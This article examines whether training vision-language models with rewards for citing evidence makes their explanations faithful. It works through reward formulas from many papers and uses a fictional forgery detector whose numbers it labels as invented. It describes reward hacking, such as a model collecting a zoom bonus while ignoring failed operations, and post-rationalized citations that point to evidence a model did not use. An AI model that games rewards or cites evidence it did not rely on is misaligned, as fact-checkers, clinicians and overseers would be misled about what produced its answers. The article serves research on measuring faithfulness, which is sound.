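# Does Rewarding a Model for Citing Evidence Make Its Explanations Faithful to That Evidence?

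## What it means for an explanation to be faithful to evidence

An explanation of a model's answer is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects what produced the answer. Many AI systems now explain each answer, often by pointing to something a person can inspect, such as a box on an image, a zoomed-in crop, a heatmap or a passage from a document. Developers increasingly train models with rewards for such explanations. A model can earn these rewards by citing evidence it did not use to reach its answer.

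This section uses a fictional forgery detector as an example, and all its numbers are invented. The detector is a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text. Given a photograph of a politician at a lectern, it returns the verdict "fake" with a probability of 0.94, draws a box around the mouth and writes that the edge of the lower lip is blurred. That sentence is a free-form explanation, which is text in which a model explains its answer in its own words. The box marks the cited signal, which is the intermediate evidence that an explanation refers to.

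The sentence about the lip explains the verdict only if the lip is blurred, the blur made a difference to the verdict, and the sentence leaves out nothing else that mattered. A picture editor can check whether the lip is blurred by looking at the photograph, but the other two conditions concern how the detector works, which the photograph doesn't show.

### Reference, support, dependence and disclosure

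These conditions have separate names:

- Reference: the explanation names or points to the cited signal, whether or not what it says is true.
- Support: what the explanation says is true of the cited signal.
- Dependence: the answer or explanation would change if the content of the cited signal changed.
- Disclosure: the explanation mentions the factors that influenced the answer and leaves out those that did not.

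Let c be the content of the box, r the rest of the photograph, and f(c, r) the probability of "fake". If we replace c with different content c′, such as the same mouth with a sharp lip, and leave r unchanged, the difference f(c, r) − f(c′, r) measures how much the verdict depended on the blur.

An explanation can refer to part of an image that doesn't support it. Suppose a detector draws a box around the mouth in a photograph and writes that the lip is blurred, when the lip is actually sharp. *EviDet* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for detecting AI-generated images, calls this a forensic hallucination, meaning that the explanation cites an artifact that is absent from the image.

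A visible flaw can support a verdict that does not depend on it. Suppose that this time the lip really is blurred, and a human examiner would agree, but the detector based its verdict on a bookshelf in the background with a repeating texture typical of image generators. Replacing the mouth in the box with a sharp one moves the probability of "fake" from 0.94 to 0.93, while replacing the bookshelf with a clean one lowers it to 0.12. The description is true and the verdict may well be right, but the blur barely affected the verdict. Zhang and colleagues draw their main distinction here, between artifacts and evidence. An artifact is an observable trace that may indicate manipulation, and it becomes evidence only when someone has shown that it supports the detector's prediction. The worry has some basis in practice. *Beyond Generation* (2026), on multimodal models as deepfake detectors, reviews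 work on the "Clever Hans" effect, in which a model scores well by finding visual shortcuts in the test data instead of recognising facial anomalies.

The same gap exists for text. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) examines systems that retrieve documents, answer a question and cite the documents in the answer. When asked for the capital of Germany, such a system answers "Berlin" and cites a document that contains this fact. It may have taken the answer from the document, or it may already have had the answer in its parameters from training and attached a document that agreed. The output is identical in both cases. The second case is an example of post-rationalization, which means reaching an answer first and attaching a fitting citation or reason afterwards.

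Dependence can also hold without disclosure. Suppose sharpening the lip lowers the probability from 0.94 to 0.55, which shows that the verdict depends on the mouth. Saving the photograph in a different file format, with the mouth unchanged, lowers it from 0.94 to 0.50, but the explanation mentions only the lip. Zhang and colleagues list file format among the spurious cues that detectors can use when they learn from labels alone. Disclosure also fails when an explanation includes details that did not affect the verdict. If the detector also cites an uneven shadow and an odd earring, neither of which had any effect, a reader cannot tell which of the three details affected the verdict.

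The four terms do not form a strict hierarchy. A verdict can depend on the mouth while the explanation describes the mouth wrongly, so dependence is possible without support. Published definitions differ on whether such a case could count as faithful. Wallat and colleagues consider a citation faithful only if the document is among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal impact on it. For testing, it is more useful to check support separately and treat dependence and disclosure as the two testable parts of faithfulness, because a person can often establish support by inspection but cannot establish the other two that way.

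### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to humans. Much later work has adopted these definitions. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation.

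They also argue that people cannot grade faithfulness by reading explanations. Anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility instead. The objection also applies to human-made labels. A hand-drawn mask of the area that a forger edited shows where the forgery is, but the detector may have used something else. The difference between faithfulness and plausibility is easiest to see when the detector is wrong. If it calls a genuine photograph fake because of harmless compression noise, a faithful explanation has to name the noise, even though raters would probably prefer a sentence about the lip.

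Explanations can help people make better decisions without being faithful, so measuring those decisions does not establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier with a heatmap that highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking heatmaps and would perform better, even though the highlighted words played no part in the output. Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree that can vary between tasks and inputs, because any explanation is an approximation and loses information.

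The distinction matters most to people who check the evidence. *Show Me the Work* (2025), a study of what fact-checkers need from automated tools, reports that they were particularly interested in explanations that refer to specific elements of the evidence, such as the video frames where a tool found generative-AI artefacts. A fact-checker who looks inside the detector's box and sees a blurred lip will reasonably trust the verdict more. But she has confirmed only that the evidence supports the verdict. If the detector based its verdict on the bookshelf instead, her check gives her little idea of how it will do on the next photograph, which might be a forgery in front of a bare wall.

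A clinician who sees a box around a shadow on a chest X-ray can check that the shadow is there and fits the diagnosis, but the model may have produced the diagnosis from the wording of the question. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports that a model that does this can be as accurate as one that uses the image.

Some evidence suggests that citations raise trust even when they are irrelevant. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants put their own questions to a website and received answers with zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant or drawn at random from earlier queries. Participants reported more trust when there were citations, even random ones. They reported less trust when they checked the citations, though this may be because people who already had doubts were the ones who checked. The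 study tested text citations, so applying it to boxes on images is an inference, but I expect the effect to be at least as strong there because a box takes only a glance to confirm.

### Two questions about written reasoning

So far the evidence has been part of the input. Many models also write a chain-of-thought, which is reasoning text before the final answer. The literature on chain-of-thought often conflates whether the answer depends on the stated reasoning with whether the explanation reports what influenced the answer.

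*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) uses an analogy to show how a model's reasoning text could drive its answer without being a good account of how the model reached it. A person in a room has to solve a problem on a whiteboard, but loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word in each interval. The person needs the words on the board to solve the problem, but the words don't have to describe how the person solved it, because much of the work happens in the person's head between words and the notes may be in a private shorthand.

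The two questions are easy to confuse because one example can fail on both. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model calculating the perimeter of a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm. The prompt contains a false hint that the sides add up to 32. The model may go through the geometry correctly, then copy 32 as the total without mentioning the hint. In that case, the hint determined the answer, but the explanation shows only the geometry.

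Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to judging faithfulness by whether the text mentions a hint. Reasoning that omits the hint can still carry its influence to the answer, for instance by arguing against the other options. In their view, such text may be incomplete without being unfaithful. Text that mentions the hint can also pass the test even if the hint did not drive the answer. They are right that we need separate tests for whether the text mentions the hint and whether the hint influenced the answer. The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful matters less to the fact-checker, since either way she does not learn about the bookshelf if the explanation leaves it out.

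Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, state the requirements formally, for a prompt P, a chain-of-thought C and an answer A:

- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so little doubt remains about the answer once one has read the reasoning.
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. I is mutual information, so the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer beyond what is already in the reasoning.
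- Necessity: A depends causally on C, so that changing the reasoning changes the answer.

None of these guarantees the others. If the detector writes "the lip is blurred, so the photograph is fake" before its verdict, the text is sufficient because anyone could predict the verdict from it. But the detector might have returned "fake" without writing any text.

Terms vary a good deal between papers. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), for example, scores a model's explanation of why an image is persuasive on groundedness, consistency and sensitivity. The table gives rough equivalents. The match is especially rough for completeness, which Jia and colleagues define by information content and not by what a reader would recognise as a mention.

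| Question | Term | Closest terms in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Is the description true of the cited signal? | Support | Correctness (Wallat and colleagues); groundedness (Lee and colleagues) |
| Would the answer change if the cited signal changed? | Dependence on the evidence | Decision relevance (Zhang and colleagues); sensitivity (Lee and colleagues) |
| Would the answer change if the written reasoning changed? | Dependence on the reasoning | Causal dependence (Barez and colleagues); necessity (Jia and colleagues) |
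| Does the explanation mention what influenced the answer? | Disclosure | Completeness (Barez and colleagues; Jia and colleagues) |
| Could a separate judge reach the answer from the explanation alone? | Sufficiency | Sufficiency (Jia and colleagues); consistency (Lee and colleagues) |

### Interventions

An output depends on a piece of evidence if changing the evidence would change the output. Researchers test this with an intervention, which is a deliberate change to one input or step with the rest held fixed. The audit in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* used the usual interventions. The researchers kept the question fixed and swapped in another patient's X-ray, covered the region that a radiologist had marked, or removed the image. As a control, they also covered an equal region elsewhere. A model may react to any grey patch, so only a larger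 reaction to the marked region indicates that its content affected the output.

Interventions can mislead in both directions. An edited image or text may be so unlike the training data that the answer changes for that reason alone, a problem Barez and colleagues raise for edits to reasoning text. They also describe redundancy, where a model has several routes to the same answer. Suppose the blurred lip and the bookshelf are each enough for the verdict "fake". Repairing either one alone leaves the probability of "fake" near 0.94, while repairing both lowers it to 0.10. Someone who repaired only the lip would wrongly conclude that the detector had not used it.

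### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores for its own outputs. The model receives a prompt, here a photograph and a request for a verdict, and produces several complete responses, called rollouts. A reward function, which may be a short program or another model, scores each rollout. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring rollouts more likely, and repeats the process with new prompts. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common method, scores each rollout relative to the others for the same prompt.

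An ordinary reward function takes the text of the rollout and perhaps the box as input, but not how the model arrived at them. Suppose two rollouts both contain the verdict "fake", a box around the mouth and the sentence about the lip, but the model based one verdict on the mouth and the other on the bookshelf. Both rollouts earn the same reward, and the update makes both more likely. Lee and colleagues make a similar point about rewards for the final answer alone, which can reinforce whatever explanation accompanies a correct answer. To reward a model for basing its verdict on the evidence it cites, a developer has to build an intervention into training, for example by running the detector again with a different mouth in the box, and let the result affect the score.

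## How rewards for referring to evidence are built and what they pay for

Most rewards for citing evidence do not involve an intervention. They score a rollout that the model produced from an unaltered image and question. If x is the input and y the rollout, the reward usually has this form:

R(x, y) = R_answer(x, y) + w · R_evidence(x, y) + R_format(y)

R_answer is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, R_format checks the layout, and w is the weight of the evidence term, R_evidence. Designs differ mainly in R_evidence.

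### Bonuses for drawing a box or zooming in

The simplest reward for citing evidence checks only that the model has drawn a box. *GRIT* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2025) trained small vision-language models to write box coordinates in their chain-of-thought. Its format reward gives 0.5 for each of two correctly placed pairs of markers that divide up the reasoning, and another 0.5 if the reasoning contains at least one box. Any four integers separated by commas count as a box, so a box around an empty corner of the photograph earns as much as a box around the relevant part. The answer earns at most 1.1, with 1 if GPT-4o judges it correct and up to 0.1 for word overlap with the correct answer. A wrong answer in perfect format can therefore earn 1.5, more than a correct answer with no formatting.

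A model trained with GRIT never sees the boxed region again. It continues from the original image and the coordinates it has written. Other systems return an enlarged crop, which the model sees before it goes on. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, use this reward for a system of that kind:

R(τ) = R_acc(τ) + R_format(τ) + 1[R_acc(τ) > 0] · R_tool(τ)

Here τ is the whole rollout, including any crops, and 1[·] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The model receives the bonus R_tool only if its answer is correct and it zoomed in at least once. Zheng and colleagues added the bonus because the model soon stopped zooming without it. When they also gave the bonus for wrong answers, zooming stayed at a low, constant level. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this reward as a baseline and notes that it gives no guidance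 on which tools to use. Under the formula, the bonus is also the same whether the model zooms in on the politician's mouth or the ceiling above.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Reasoner*, pay for zooming even when the answer is wrong, but only while zooming is rare:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + α · max(H − RaPR(x), 0) · 1_PR(y) + β · min(N − n(y), 0)

The first term, r, is 1 for a correct answer. RaPR(x) is the share of rollouts for the same question that use a visual operation such as a zoom, H is the target share, and 1_PR(y) is 1 if this rollout uses one. The last term is a penalty for using more operations, n(y), than a limit N. α and β are weights. With illustrative settings of H = 0.5 and α = 1, if two of eight rollouts zoom in, each of the two gets a bonus of 0.25. If four or more zoom in, the bonus is zero.

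Su and colleagues made the bonus fade to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing what its designers intended. It still occurred in a comparison model whose earlier training left out examples of recovering from a bad zoom. This model ran operations that returned errors, ignored the errors, and reached correct answers by reasoning in text, so it earned both the bonus and the reward for the answer. The final version of Pixel Reasoner had a low rate of failed operations, which rules out this crude form of reward hacking, but a model can also ignore a zoom that works.

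### Rewards for pointing to the right place

Many designs compare the model's box with a target box. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the target box around the politician's mouth is 100 pixels wide and 60 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 4,800 square pixels and together cover 7,200, so the IoU is 0.67.

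Xu, Lu and Luo (2026), in *MARE*, trained a deepfake detector that explains its verdict and lists a box for each facial region it mentions. In addition to rewards for format, a correct verdict and similarity to a human description, they use two rewards for location:

R_roi = (1/|P|) · Σ IoU(b̂_p, b_p), summed over the regions p in P

R_align = |P_box ∩ P_text| / |P_box ∪ P_text|

P is the set of regions that have both a predicted box b̂_p and a target box b_p. R_align is a Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across the two sets. An explanation that mentions the mouth and nose but boxes only the mouth scores 1/2.

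Xu and colleagues made the target boxes by searching human descriptions of each image for words such as "mouth" and locating those regions with face-landmark software. The target therefore marks where the mouth is, which would be the same in a genuine photograph. R_roi also does not count regions that the model did not box. If the description names the mouth, nose and eyes, a model that boxes only the mouth with an IoU of 0.9 scores 0.9, while a model that boxes all three with IoUs of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 scores 0.7. The reward for resembling the human description may partly offset this.

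Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Visual Grounding*, closed this loophole by averaging the location score over all target objects and giving 0 for any that the model misses. Their models write a point or a box next to each important object in the chain-of-thought. They normalise the location score separately from the other rewards, then give a correct answer a weight of 1.0 and location a weight of 0.5. They do not penalise extra boxes that match no target, because a model may find useful evidence that their labels omit. They cap the number of boxes, but below that cap a model can add irrelevant ones without lowering its reward.

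A developer who makes the forgeries can know exactly which regions are fake. In *Explainable Deepfake Detection with RL Enhanced Self-Blended Images*, Jiang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) took genuine faces, changed properties such as colour and sharpness in a copy, and blended parts of the copy back into the original. Their reward includes the Jaccard similarity between the regions the model names and the regions they altered. If they altered the mouth and nose and the model names the mouth and left eye, the similarity is 1/3, because one region is shared out of the three named or altered. Unlike a landmark box, this target marks the manipulation itself, but it does not show what the detector used, which is also true of a hand-drawn mask.

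### Rewards for what the explanation says

Some rewards compare the model's explanation with a sample explanation. In *Metric-Aligned Group Relative Policy Optimization for Explainable Deepfake Detection*, Dragar, Peer and colleagues (2026) used the reward BERTScore-F1 + 0.3 · r_fmt to train a model for a competition. BERTScore uses a language model to match the words of two texts by meaning, and r_fmt checks a line that states the verdict. Neither term takes the image as input.

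In this system, separate image classifiers decide the verdict before the explanation is written, so the explanation cannot affect it. The explanation model then receives a prompt for signs of forgery or signs of authenticity, depending on the verdict. Dragar and colleagues report that when the classifiers are wrong, the explanation model produces evidence for the wrong class. If the classifiers labeled a genuine photograph of the politician as fake, the explanation model might describe a blurred lip that isn't there.

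Reinforcement learning raised BERTScore from 0.686 to 0.712 and a "grounding" score from 0.310 to 0.341 on 10,000 test images. The grounding score is computed without the image and measures whether the explanation mentions the same objects and claims as the sample. A second model, which shortens explanations for non-experts, improved on its official score but became more repetitive, because it learned to overuse words such as "sticker" and "doll" that were common in the sample summaries.

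Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025), in *Chart-RVR*, trained models to answer questions about charts. Before reasoning about the question, the model has to state the type of chart and reconstruct the table of data behind it. One reward gives credit for each correct column heading and cell, so it checks statements against the image's known content and pays for support. Another compares the reasoning steps with a sample solution, using the similarity

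s(a, b) = (1 + cos(φ(a), φ(b))) / 2

where φ turns a text into a vector and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Sinha and colleagues introduced this term because a model that earns rewards only for final answers can guess correctly or "retrofit a rationale". But they obtained the sample solutions by giving a larger model each question together with its correct answer. The samples may themselves be post-rationalizations, and the reward makes the trained model's reasoning more like them.

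Both terms improved accuracy. On EvoChart, a set of irregular charts unlike the training data, accuracy was 38.9% with rewards for format, length and the answer. Adding the chart type and table rewards raised it to 51.7%, and then adding the reasoning reward raised it to 53.4%. On ChartFC, a set of yes/no questions, the reasoning reward made the larger difference, raising accuracy from 63.9% to 77.6%.

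*PRPO* (Nguyen, Khan and colleagues, 2026) scores a deepfake explanation one paragraph at a time. It extracts keywords from each paragraph and compares them with the whole image using CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors so that matching pairs lie close together. A second reward checks the final verdict against the paragraphs before it. A paragraph counts as a vote for "fake" if it uses words such as "unnatural" and for "real" if it uses words such as "authentic", and the reward is 1 if the verdict agrees with the majority.

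Neither reward uses the correct label, so the method can work on new, unlabelled images. But a response that describes unnatural features for four paragraphs and then answers "fake" gets the full reward for agreement even when the photograph is genuine. A model can also choose "fake" first and write the four paragraphs to match. The image comparison is coarse too, since keywords like "lip" and "edge" may score about the same whether the lip is blurred or sharp, because both photographs show a face.

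### Rewards for the answer and format alone

In *Ground-R1* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the model draws a box on the image, receives the crop and then answers. It is rewarded only for answering correctly and using the required tags, not for where it places the box. During training, the model samples four boxes per question and two answers per box. If answers are correct more often after a good crop, GRPO makes good boxes more likely without anyone labelling them.

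Something like this seems to have happened. Box accuracy rose to about 67.5% during training. Adding a reward for overlap (IoU) with human-labelled boxes raised accuracy on VisCoT, a collection of visual question sets, only from 81.7% to 82.0%. A model trained by reinforcement learning without the box step reached 78.0%.

The improvement in the boxes is indirect evidence that the crops influenced the answers. But the boxes could also have improved because a rollout that starts with a correct reading of the question is more likely to contain both a good box and a correct answer, even if the model ignores the crop and answers from the full image, which is still available to it.

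### What happens in one GRPO group

For each rollout i in a group for the same prompt, GRPO calculates an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose the forgery detector earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0.5 for any reference to a region. It produces four rollouts for a fake photograph, with these invented results:

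| Rollout | What determined the verdict | Verdict | Region cited | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mouth | Correct | Mouth | 1.5 | 0.90 |
| B | Background | Correct | Mouth | 1.5 | 0.90 |
| C | Mouth | Correct | None | 1.0 | −0.30 |
| D | Background | Wrong | Mouth | 0.5 | −1.51 |

The mean reward is 1.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.415. Training reinforces rollout B, which used the background but cited the mouth, as much as rollout A, which used the mouth. It makes rollout C less likely, although C's verdict is correct and was based on the mouth. Without the bonus, A, B and C would each have an advantage of 0.58. The bonus therefore makes the detector cite the mouth more often without rewarding it for using the mouth.

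Adjusting the formula still leaves A and B with equal advantages, because their rewards are equal. If the developer gives the bonus only for correct verdicts, as Zheng and colleagues do, the advantages become 0.82, 0.82, 0 and −1.63. Sinha and colleagues divide by the standard deviation only when it is greater than 1, which would give roughly 0.38, 0.38, −0.13 and −0.63 for the rewards in the table.

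Rewarding a box's location can make explanations less faithful. Suppose a rollout bases its verdict on the bookshelf and draws its box there. If the target box is around the mouth, this rollout gets 1.0, the same as rollout C, and training makes it less likely. Rollout B, which used the background but boxed the mouth, still gets 1.5. A developer might want to discourage reliance on the bookshelf, but the detector can respond by moving the box while still basing its verdict on the bookshelf.

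Whether rollouts like A or like B become more common depends partly on which kind the detector produces more often at the start, since that kind supplies more of the reinforced examples. Su and colleagues found that their models were initially much better at textual reasoning than at using zooms, and that many training questions did not require a zoom. Under those conditions, rollouts that mention a crop without using it could easily be more common at the start.

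### Why scoring the output cannot separate use from mention

The problem is not specific to GRPO or to a simple bonus. As before, let c be the content of the cited region and r the rest of the photograph, so that x = (c, r). Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's parameters θ to increase the average reward

J(θ) = E_x E_{y ∼ π_θ(· | x)} [R(x, y)]

where π_θ(· | x) is the probability distribution over rollouts for input x. Dependence is a difference between π_θ(· | c, r) and π_θ(· | c′, r), where c′ is other content for the same region. If the altered photograph (c′, r) is not in the training data, J contains no term for how the model responds to it. Two detectors can behave identically on every training photograph, while only one of them would change its verdict if someone sharpened the lip. Both have the same average reward.

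A better judge of the output would not remove this limit. It could detect that the lip is actually sharp, or that the explanation contradicts the verdict, but it would still have to give two identical rollouts on the same photograph the same score.

The reward for correct verdicts discourages a shortcut, but only where the shortcut and the real evidence lead to different verdicts in the training data. For example, a detector that relies on the bookshelf will fail on forgeries in front of a bare wall, and a training set with many photographs may include some.

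The method of Jiang and colleagues shows how strong this pressure can be. Each of their forgeries is identical to the genuine image they made it from, except in the blended region. If training includes both images with their correct labels, a detector that gets both right must depend on that region. This pressure comes from the choice of images and the reward for the verdict, so it would exist without any reward for naming the region. It also does not determine which clue the detector uses within the region, so the detector might respond to a change in colour but write about blur.

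A model trained with these rewards may use the evidence, but a high reward does not show that it does, so developers need a separate test.

### What the papers measured

The papers mostly evaluate accuracy, box location or text quality. The table lists each paper's main measurements and any change it made to the evidence or the reference to it.

| Source | Main measurements | Change to the evidence or reference |
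|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Answer accuracy, box overlap, match between boxes and text | Deleted box coordinates, then compared attention |
| Zheng and colleagues | Answer accuracy, box overlap, number of zooms | None |
| Su and colleagues | Answer accuracy, rates of use and failure of visual operations | None |
| Xu and colleagues | Accuracy and related scores for the verdict | None |
| Zhang, Deng and colleagues | Answer accuracy | None |
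| Jiang and colleagues | Scores for separating real from fake images | None |
| Dragar and colleagues | Verdict accuracy, similarity to sample explanations | None |
| Sinha and colleagues | Answer accuracy, table errors, usefulness of the reasoning to another model | None |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Verdict accuracy, rated quality of reasoning | None |
| Cao and colleagues | Answer accuracy, box accuracy | None |

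Fan and colleagues came closest to testing dependence. They took 100 questions and split each chain-of-thought at the marker where the model starts to reconsider. They deleted the boxes from the first part, had the model write the second part again, and measured its attention to the image over the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words). Attention is a set of internal weights that control how much each part of the input contributes at a given step. Attention to the image was higher overall when the boxes were present.

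This suggests that writing coordinates affects later processing, which the other papers did not test. But Fan and colleagues did not report whether the answers changed. They also deleted the reference and left the image intact, so the result does not show whether the content of the boxed region mattered. Average attention to the whole image can rise without the model using that region.

The GRIT paper also checks whether the boxes match the text. GPT-4o was given the model's reasoning with the coordinates hidden and two copies of the image, one with the model's boxes and one with random boxes, and chose the copy that better fitted the reasoning. Models trained with GRIT did better than models that had received only examples, but worse than 20 explanations written by people. Random boxes are easy to beat, and a box added after the fact could match the text perfectly. In one of the paper's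 examples, the output states that there are six zebras and then lists seven boxes, the correct number, so at least in that case the stated count did not come from counting the boxes.

Sinha and colleagues tested something closer to sufficiency. They measured how much a chain-of-thought raised the probability a larger model assigned to the correct answer, compared with seeing only the chart and question. Their model's reasoning helped more than a conventionally fine-tuned model's on four of the five sets they report, but less on the full ChartQA set. The score does not measure whether the model that wrote the reasoning relied on it.

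Jiang and colleagues interpret their results as showing that the keyword reward directs the model to important features in the forged regions, but the evidence for this is slight. After reinforcement learning with the keyword reward, AUC (the probability that a detector ranks a random fake above a random genuine image) rose from 0.881 to 0.882 on one test set and from 0.804 to 0.815 on another. Even these gains may come from the other rewards, because the comparison is with the model before reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues write more generally that accuracy, AUC and text-similarity scores are becoming insufficient for assessing the consistency and explainability of deepfake detectors.

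### The case for rewarding references

A reference gives people something to inspect, whereas a vague explanation such as "the face looks unnatural" is hard to dispute. References also make it easier to design tests of whether the detector relies on the evidence it cites. If the detector cites the mouth, a tester knows which region to alter and what result to expect. Rewarding references alone can therefore be a useful first stage, provided someone carries out the test.

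Learning to cite evidence can also improve accuracy. Zhang, Deng and colleagues made the fairest comparison, training three versions of a model on the same images, questions, answers and reasoning, except that the reasoning included no coordinates for one version, boxes for another and points for the third. On two counting benchmarks and four spatial-relations benchmarks, the versions with coordinates beat both the original model and the version trained without coordinates. On spatial relations, these 4-billion-parameter models matched and sometimes beat a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family. Points worked better than boxes for counting, and the explicit location reward helped most with boxes on spatial questions.

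This is good evidence that training with coordinates improves answers, but the training could do so in two ways. The model may use the coordinates it has written to answer, or learning to produce coordinates may improve its general perception of where things are, with the written coordinates playing no part in the answer. We cannot tell from accuracy alone which explanation is right, because the versions with coordinates received extra information during training about each object's location. The distinction may not matter to a developer who only needs correct answers.

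The strongest reason to expect a model's answers to depend on the evidence it cites is that some questions are very hard to answer without that evidence. If a sign is too small to read in the full image, a model that answers correctly more often than chance probably used the enlarged crop. This fits the results of Zheng and colleagues, who compared DeepEyes with a model they trained by reinforcement learning on the same data but with text-only reasoning. On HR-Bench 8K, which has extremely large images, DeepEyes scored 72.6% and the text-only model 60.8%. On HR-Bench 4K, which has smaller images, the text-only model was slightly ahead, at 75.4% to 75.1%. On V*, which also tests small details, DeepEyes led by 90.1% to 88.5%.

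The comparison of bonuses is harder to interpret. The model scored 75.1% on HR-Bench 4K with the conditional bonus for zooming and 53.4% with no bonus. But a model that has stopped zooming should score about the same as the text-only model, which scored 75.4%. Much of the bonus's apparent benefit may therefore come from something that went wrong in the run without it.

The choice of training questions may matter as much as the bonus. Zheng and colleagues removed questions that a base model always or never answered correctly. Among questions about fine detail, they kept only those a model could solve by zooming in on the correct region. A stricter filter would also require the model to fail without the crop, so that a correct answer would be stronger evidence that the model used it.

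Forgery detection is difficult for this approach because there are only two possible verdicts. If half the training photographs are fake, a detector that guesses will be right half the time. Under a bonus like the one in DeepEyes, a detector that zooms in before guessing will also be rewarded for zooming in whenever its guess is correct.

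## Checking what an explanation says against the image

A person or a second vision-language model, called a judge, can check whether the image supports an explanation. Judges cost much less: Lee and colleagues estimate about $0.017 per explanation for theirs, compared with $0.60 for three human annotators. But judges often disagree with people, and their results depend heavily on how the developer divides up the explanation and which labels the judge can use.

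### A worked example

A thorough check has five steps:

1. Split the explanation into single claims.
2. Separate claims about what is visible from inferences.
3. Choose whether the judge sees the whole image or only the cited region.
4. Label each visible claim as supported, contradicted or undecidable.
5. Have people label a sample of the same claims, and measure how well the judge agrees with them.

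Suppose the forgery detector calls the photograph of the politician fake and writes: "The edge of the lower lip is blurred, while the rest of the face is sharp. The flag pin on his left lapel has a smeared outline. The mouth looks unnatural, so someone has replaced it using software." The check might give these invented results:

| Claim | Type | What the judge needs to see | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
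| The edge of the lower lip is blurred | Visible | The box around the mouth | Supported |
| The rest of the face is sharp | Visible | The whole photograph | Contradicted: the ears and hair are blurred too |
| He has a flag pin on his left lapel | Visible | The whole photograph | Undecidable: a microphone hides the lapel |
| The outline of the pin is smeared | Visible | The whole photograph | Undecidable, for the same reason |
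| The mouth looks unnatural | Too vague to label | – | None |
| Someone has replaced the mouth using software | Inference | – | None |

The photograph supports one of the four visible claims, so the explanation scores 25%. If the developer leaves out undecidable claims, the score is 50%. Published methods treat undecidable claims differently. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) counts any claim that the image does not support as an error. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) gives its judge only the labels "faithful" and "unfaithful", so the judge must assign one of them to each undecidable claim. Counting undecidable claims as errors is safer for a reward, because otherwise a model is not penalized for describing details that nobody can check.

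The contradicted claim weakens the explanation more than the average suggests. Blur on the lip alone may point to an edit, but blur across the whole face may only mean that the camera was out of focus. Lee and colleagues therefore reject a whole explanation if any of its central claims fails.

### Splitting an explanation into claims

Visual entailment is the standard task of deciding whether an image supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it undecided. In *Atomic Visual Entailment*, Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds (2026) studied whether splitting the statement helps. They asked a language model to break each statement into the fewest self-contained facts that cover its meaning, replacing unclear pronouns and adding nothing new. One author checked 100 results by hand and found that 98 added nothing and 96 left nothing out.

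Splitting statements into separate facts barely improved accuracy alone. On a test set of 17,901 items, the best result was 75.4% when a model judged the whole statement and 75.7% when it saw the separate facts together. In another test, models judged each fact in isolation, and a rule combined the labels. Any contradicted fact made the whole statement contradicted, and the statement counted as supported only if every fact was supported. This corrected 468 of the errors made on whole statements but introduced 644 new ones. Isolated facts lose their context, and a mistake on one of them can decide the final label. In the example, a judge should therefore see the detector's full sentence even when it labels only the part about the lip.

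Vethiappan and colleagues did better by collecting twelve predictions for each statement, from two models with different prompts, and training a small classifier to combine them. The classifier reached 80.3% accuracy, compared with 76.9% for a majority vote. Undecided statements remained the hardest. The majority vote recognised 55.1% of them and the classifier 68.2%, so a judge would be most likely to err on the claims about the hidden pin. Making twelve predictions per statement would also take a lot of compute in a reward that has to score thousands of rollouts.

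Splitting a claim too finely can inflate its score. If the edge of a face's lower lip is sharp, the claim that it is blurred is false. But splitting that claim into "there is a face", "the face has a lower lip", "the lip has an edge" and "the edge is blurred" gives a score of 75%, because three of the four parts are true. Fine splitting can also make a judge too strict. When Lee and colleagues had GPT-5 verify an explanation's facts one by one, its F1 score for recognising well-grounded explanations was 0.61, compared with 0.91 when it judged the whole explanation. (F1 combines the share of well-grounded explanations that the judge accepts with the share of its acceptances that are right.) When checking facts one by one, GPT-5 rejected many reasonable interpretations and was only slightly better at recognising ungrounded explanations, with an F1 of 0.26 instead of 0.23.

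No photograph could clearly contradict a vague claim such as "the mouth looks unnatural", so a judge that accepts it rewards the detector for saying nothing specific. Leaving such claims unscored is better, but the detector can still avoid errors by replacing specific claims with vague ones. Developers can limit this by requiring a minimum number of claims specific enough for a photograph to contradict.

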